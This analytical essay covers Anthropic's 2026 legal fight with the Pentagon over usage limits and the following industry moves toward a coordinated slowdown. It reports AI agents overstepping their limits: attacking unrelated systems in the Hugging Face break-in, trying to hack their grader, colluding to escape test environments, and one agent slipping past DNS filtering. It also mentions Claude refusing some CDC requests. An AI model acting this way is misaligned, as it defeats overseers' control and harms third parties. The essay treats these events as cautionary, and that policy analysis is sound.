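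Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked very little of what the Pentagon planned to do. The dispute was mostly about who would decide what was allowed if those plans changed.

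### What each side feared

Pentagon officials worried most about emergencies. In a court declaration, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would leave commanders without a fixed rule to plan around, because they couldn't know in advance what the company would decide during a missile attack.

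Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence in court contradicted this. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. They still argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

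There is also little evidence that the limits ever hindered the military. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but he did not say that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The government also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

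Anthropic argued that these limits served the country as well as its own principles. A weapon that picks the wrong target can kill friendly soldiers or civilians, and an army that kills civilians can make its enemies stronger, as the studies of Iraq and Vietnam found. It may also lose public support for military AI in general, and Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous killing was the least popular use. Like the restrictive rules of engagement in Afghanistan, a limit could be wise in general and still lead to deaths in a particular battle.

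Both sides also used the unpredictability of AI models in their arguments. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous killing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that when an appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and she and a colleague suggested that this helped justify the Pentagon's caution about its supplier. But OpenAI's and xAI's models are black boxes too, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

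### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
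| First decision | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation illegal | 25 September: designation legal, by two votes to one |

The March injunction did not force the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin (2026), the judge in San Francisco, wrote that the Pentagon was free to move to other AI suppliers as long as it did so lawfully. In April the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in place after weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. As a result, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could continue to work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

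In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond. Anthropic had restricted the same two uses for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public.

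Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 10 September he told an audience in Washington that the designation under the 2018 law still stood, and called the D.C. Circuit case "the more important one".

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two weeks later. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains how the judges disagreed. The majority decided that a supplier's conduct can make it a risk even without hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing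 and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. Near the end of the year, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin had struck down the wider ban on other agencies' use of Claude and on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

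### What Anthropic lost and gained

The agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. At its full value of $200 million over two years, it would have brought in $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These figures exclude later military contracts, which could have been much larger.

The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of the agreement did. In March Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the agreement could have paid in a year. But Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, and its forecast assumed that the ban would take full effect. Lin blocked most of the ban within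 a month.

The losses by then were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that the partner's switch had cost the company over $100 million in expected future sales, and that negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble. Some of those deals may have gone through later. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the following months, and it isn't known how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

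Many consumers took Anthropic's side. On 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT's app that day as on the day before. The dispute was not the only cause of Claude's rise, because Anthropic's advertising during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier had already increased downloads. In June, ChatGPT was still far more popular than Claude in Zou's survey.

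The dispute also won Anthropic allies. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The only brief it lists for the Pentagon is Thayer's. Some of Anthropic's supporters may not have liked its limits, and trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

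By 10 September, Michael said, Anthropic's rivals had taken over about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work with Claude, including everything in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and planning operations. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline had just passed. No public figures show how much OpenAI or xAI earned from the change, but Anthropic's limits were plainly a handicap in competing for the Pentagon's business.

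Michael also said that troops who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But he had a reason to praise the change, since he had written the memorandum that justified the designation, and he was comparing the newer ChatGPT with a product the Pentagon had spent six months removing. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, mainly because the government systems didn't allow AI agents or access to email. Neither comparison shows whether Anthropic's two limits made Claude less useful to soldiers.

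### A handicap made by the buyer

A limit can lose a customer because it makes the product worse. If the Pentagon had wanted autonomous weapons that Claude's terms ruled out, it could have bought another model for them. Anthropic would then have lost at most the agreement and future military sales, much as Google did after 2018. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

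Most of the harm Anthropic feared came from the government's attempt to take away its other customers, which few buyers could do. A bank that dislikes a supplier's terms can switch to another, but it can't order hundreds of other companies to stop dealing with that supplier. Yet even the government limited its hostility when it wanted the product. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

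The two courts also disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, and that officials might well have made a quiet deal with the company afterwards. OpenAI's agreement supports her view, since it included some limits on the same two uses. If she is right, a supplier might avoid punishment by not publicizing its limits, but then customers and recruits couldn't reward it for them. If the D.C. Circuit majority is right, a supplier's power to enforce such limits is enough to justify excluding it, even if it never criticizes the government publicly.

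The dispute can change what other suppliers expect. An executive who has watched it might reasonably give up a restriction on military use to protect the company's civilian sales, even if the restriction had never hindered an operation. But one supplier's dispute with one administration can't show how other governments, or a later American president, would treat the same limits.

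## The 2026 calls for a shared slowdown

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, although their own companies could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In July 2026, staff at rival companies again took a common position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said the world lacked tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

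The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. To make every company slow down at the same time, a government would first need, for example, a way to check that none of them was cheating. They blamed competitive pressure for companies' reluctance to slow down by themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

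Some signatories had a say in how fast their companies moved, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. Employees of those two companies who signed after the endorsements therefore risked little. Signing a statement that urged their own employer to slow down first would have been riskier, and its signature count would have been better evidence of how many employees think a company can do that and stay competitive.

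John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. If researchers at every company privately favour a joint slowdown but assume that their rivals' staff don't, a public list of names corrects that mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race can continue merely because each firm expects the other to race, so the correction could matter a great deal. But it doesn't make it any safer for a company to slow down first, because the signatories also told one another how strong the pressure against slowing down was.

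### From June to September

In June, the companies had already taken positions on a slowdown. Anthropic said that pausing alone would be easier for a company but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

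Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, didn't believe Anthropic meant its call for a slowdown. He told *Scientific American* he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

OpenAI argued the same week that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic was therefore waiting for its rivals, while OpenAI was waiting for governments. Both positions allowed the companies to continue developing AI in the meantime.

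In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

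His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

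Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one. He said the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous AI, whereas current models are dangerous enough to study. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

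He had come to think that the danger was greater and that extra time was more useful. Neither reason has to do with competitors, and he did not write that slowing down had become cheaper or that customers had started to reward it. A company can thus come to favour a slowdown while still believing that slowing down alone would hurt it badly.

### Three steps, one of them unilateral

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its models, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments and to verify that everyone complies.

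The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking regardless of what its rivals did. That step doesn't slow the company down much, if at all, and the steps that would slow it down depend on competitors and governments. Amodei had a legal reason to wait as well as a commercial one, because some agreements between competitors would need government support.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could still make a shared slowdown easier to reach, because they could notice a secret training run long before a rival saw the finished model. The arrangement has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

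In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as other organisations with evaluators at the company.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

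This looks like the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. But the government was recommending similar steps by then, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Using evaluators also sets a company back much less than a long delay would, so OpenAI's decision to copy the practice is little evidence that it would copy a more demanding restraint.

### The endorsements

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's proposal within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

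Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. A few days later, Altman told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that news that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting came out the day before Amodei's essay appeared. The essay therefore can't have been what persuaded him. Some researchers had resigned or issued public warnings, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had worked together to escape their test environments.

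OpenAI was also short of computing power. So many people were using its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A joint slowdown in research could have freed chips for paying customers, so OpenAI might have had a commercial reason to welcome one, though there is no sign that this was Altman's motive.

None of these executives promised in September to slow down even if the others refused. A chief executive gives up very little by endorsing a common limit that doesn't exist yet, and refusing to endorse one might have looked reckless so soon after the Hugging Face attack. The sacrifices companies made before any agreement existed are better evidence of their intentions.

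### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August when, on 20 September, an agent in training escaped its restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools.

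The agent had been told to look up information. It failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article on the Beijing news site Qianlong. The company abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

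OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Since then, the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies kept running during the September pause, so OpenAI lost research time but probably few sales. It did not wait for its rivals to stop, though Altman had talked about a coordinated pause only days before the incident. The pause is good evidence that a frontier company will briefly slow down alone to fix a fault it has found in its own systems, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year because of a danger all its competitors share.

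OpenAI also delayed its share offering. Such a delay can be expensive, but companies postpone offerings for many reasons, including doubts about what investors would pay. It therefore isn't clear how much of the cost OpenAI accepted for the sake of safety.

### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law and listed steps Anthropic was already taking. The main step was to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

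Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could keep using Anthropic's current models. The immediate loss was therefore in research, and any lost sales would come later, when the next model arrived late.

Other steps affected sales sooner. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". It had paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse were good enough, which delayed some launches, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring.

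Anthropic was also moving people off work that makes models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and similar work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. These moves are probably a stronger commitment than the delay, because a company can end a pause in a day but needs longer to rebuild a team.

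Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that didn't slow down, the delay would use up almost half its lead. He also puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so the same delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

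Amodei asked lawmakers to require much more of the whole industry than Anthropic was doing alone:

| Measure | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | Government power to block training or deployment above set thresholds | Delay of at least six weeks in training, and some later releases |
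| Admit evaluators with employee-like access | At every frontier company | Already in place |

The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during it. If a company trains a model that advances the frontier every four months, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of capability research for about 12% of that time, and a 60- to 90-day wait for half to three quarters of it. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress slows by less than these proportions.

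Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it would wait if its rivals had to wait too. This is a rough indication of how much restraint it thinks it can manage alone. Part of the difference could reflect caution about an untested procedure, since Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

### How investors responded

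Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to damage the company.

One explanation is that investors think safety will be profitable, or that a six-week delay costs little. Another is that they were responding to something else. Nolan reports that rumours spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which could have made the company look more valuable. Parekh adds that the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, and newly listed shares often move sharply.

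One day's price can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need many announcements of safety delays to find out, just as Crosignani and colleagues needed many listings to estimate what export controls cost. Still, these investors didn't punish restraint, and anyone who claims that investors always do has to explain why.

### "Then slow down yourselves"

David Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Landymore (2026) made the same point as a joke in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wishing that somebody could do something about Altman's worries. Anthropic had in effect answered this in June by arguing against pausing unilaterally.

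The challenge was still partly fair, because OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that the companies had more room to act alone than their June statements implied. But Sacks had also warned that slowing down would help America's adversaries, and a voluntary slowdown would help them as much as a compulsory one of the same length. If he believed that warning, he is unlikely to have wanted the companies to accept the challenge.

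Critics have also long suspected AI companies of asking for regulation that would protect them from competition, a practice known as regulatory capture. Amodei's proposal gives this suspicion mixed support. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small startup wouldn't have to pay for the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules or shield compliant companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for both. On the other hand, Anthropic already does some of what his proposal would require.

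Karpf points out that Anthropic was already winning when its chief executive asked everybody to slow down. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that affects every company equally can help the leader. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and everybody then works at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach where the leader is today, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long.

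The leader also gives something up, because it might otherwise have pulled further ahead. Altman and Musk, who ran two of the companies that would have stayed behind Anthropic, supported the proposal, but their support is a weaker answer to Karpf because it didn't commit them to anything. A common rule could favour the leader less, for instance by letting companies that are behind continue until they reach a set level of capability.

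Amodei prefers rules of that general type for another reason, which is that they give companies an incentive to make their models safer. Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow AI down, either limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking the training and release of new models until their safeguards are ready. He is more enthusiastic about blocking models, because a company that finishes its safeguards early could move on early, so safety work would help it compete. A limit on computing power would delay careful and careless companies equally.

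Some people who share Amodei's fears think he is doing too little. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

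Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top itself. In his view, Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so this is a bad bargain. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in. Other companies might then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices and copy them, in which case a mistaken belief about competition would have made those companies more careful.

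### Washington

The US government had also changed its position since Vance's attack on regulation in 2025, though more on testing than on speed. By May 2026 it was making agreements with companies to test their models before release, and in June it briefly applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

President Trump pushed back against the call for a slowdown, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. Yet on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, the administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of safeguards, including safety controls and audits, and Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

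The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies may advance, so a government that feared losing to China could still sign it. It comes close to a common rule for the safety measures that companies were already willing to accept, but it leaves out a slowdown, which the employees had said no company would attempt alone.

Voters may have more influence on the next steps. Johnson describes the November midterms as partly a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, which the party then won. Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a company must pause.

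### Beijing

In November, Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials have objected mainly to the export controls he wants to combine with a slowdown.

The two governments have still cooperated a little. Around the time of a state visit in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. A hotline could help prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, and neither country has to slow down to use it.

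The Chinese press has taken at least some American warnings seriously. The article on Qianlong's site, which came from a Beijing business newspaper, described OpenAI's pauses as a warning about the real risks of capable agents that break out of isolated environments. It also mentioned Altman's support for a slower pace without suggesting that the aim was to hold China back. One newspaper article isn't government policy, but it shows that Chinese readers were hearing about the danger as well as the rivalry.

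Chinese companies' conduct varies too. Moonshot's model was among the most careful in the RefusalBench tests, but refusing dangerous requests slows a company down very little. So the result doesn't show that Moonshot or any other Chinese developer would delay a model because its American rivals had delayed theirs.

### Changed minds or safer words

The September endorsements came within hours of Amodei's essay, which suggests that these executives already thought a slowdown might be necessary, or at least useful to talk about, and that the essay made it easier to say so. Altman had told his staff much the same thing before the essay appeared. The employees' statement, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, had also made the idea respectable inside the companies.

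Some beliefs about the danger probably did change. Amodei and OpenAI both pointed to specific events of the summer, and both companies then gave up research time they could have kept. OpenAI's second pause came only weeks after the first, when its managers already knew how expensive a pause could be. By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

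Otherwise, the companies seemed to behave much as they had before. Days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic was considering a new release in response to Astra. ABC News reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic then sold shares to investors, who presumably expected it to grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

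METR's estimate mostly covers the period before Anthropic's delay, so it can't show that the delay failed. Pacing also doesn't require a company to earn or spend less, since it could spend the money on safety research and serving customers. But if the companies had already been pacing in the autumn, there should have been some sign of it beyond a few weeks of lost training.

The belief that restraint is a handicap seems to have changed least. It was part of Anthropic's case in February for dropping its promise to pause, and in November Amodei still described giving up six weeks as a large concession because rivals were so close. Anthropic had become willing to accept a greater competitive disadvantage for safety, but it had not concluded that restraint was less of a handicap than before.
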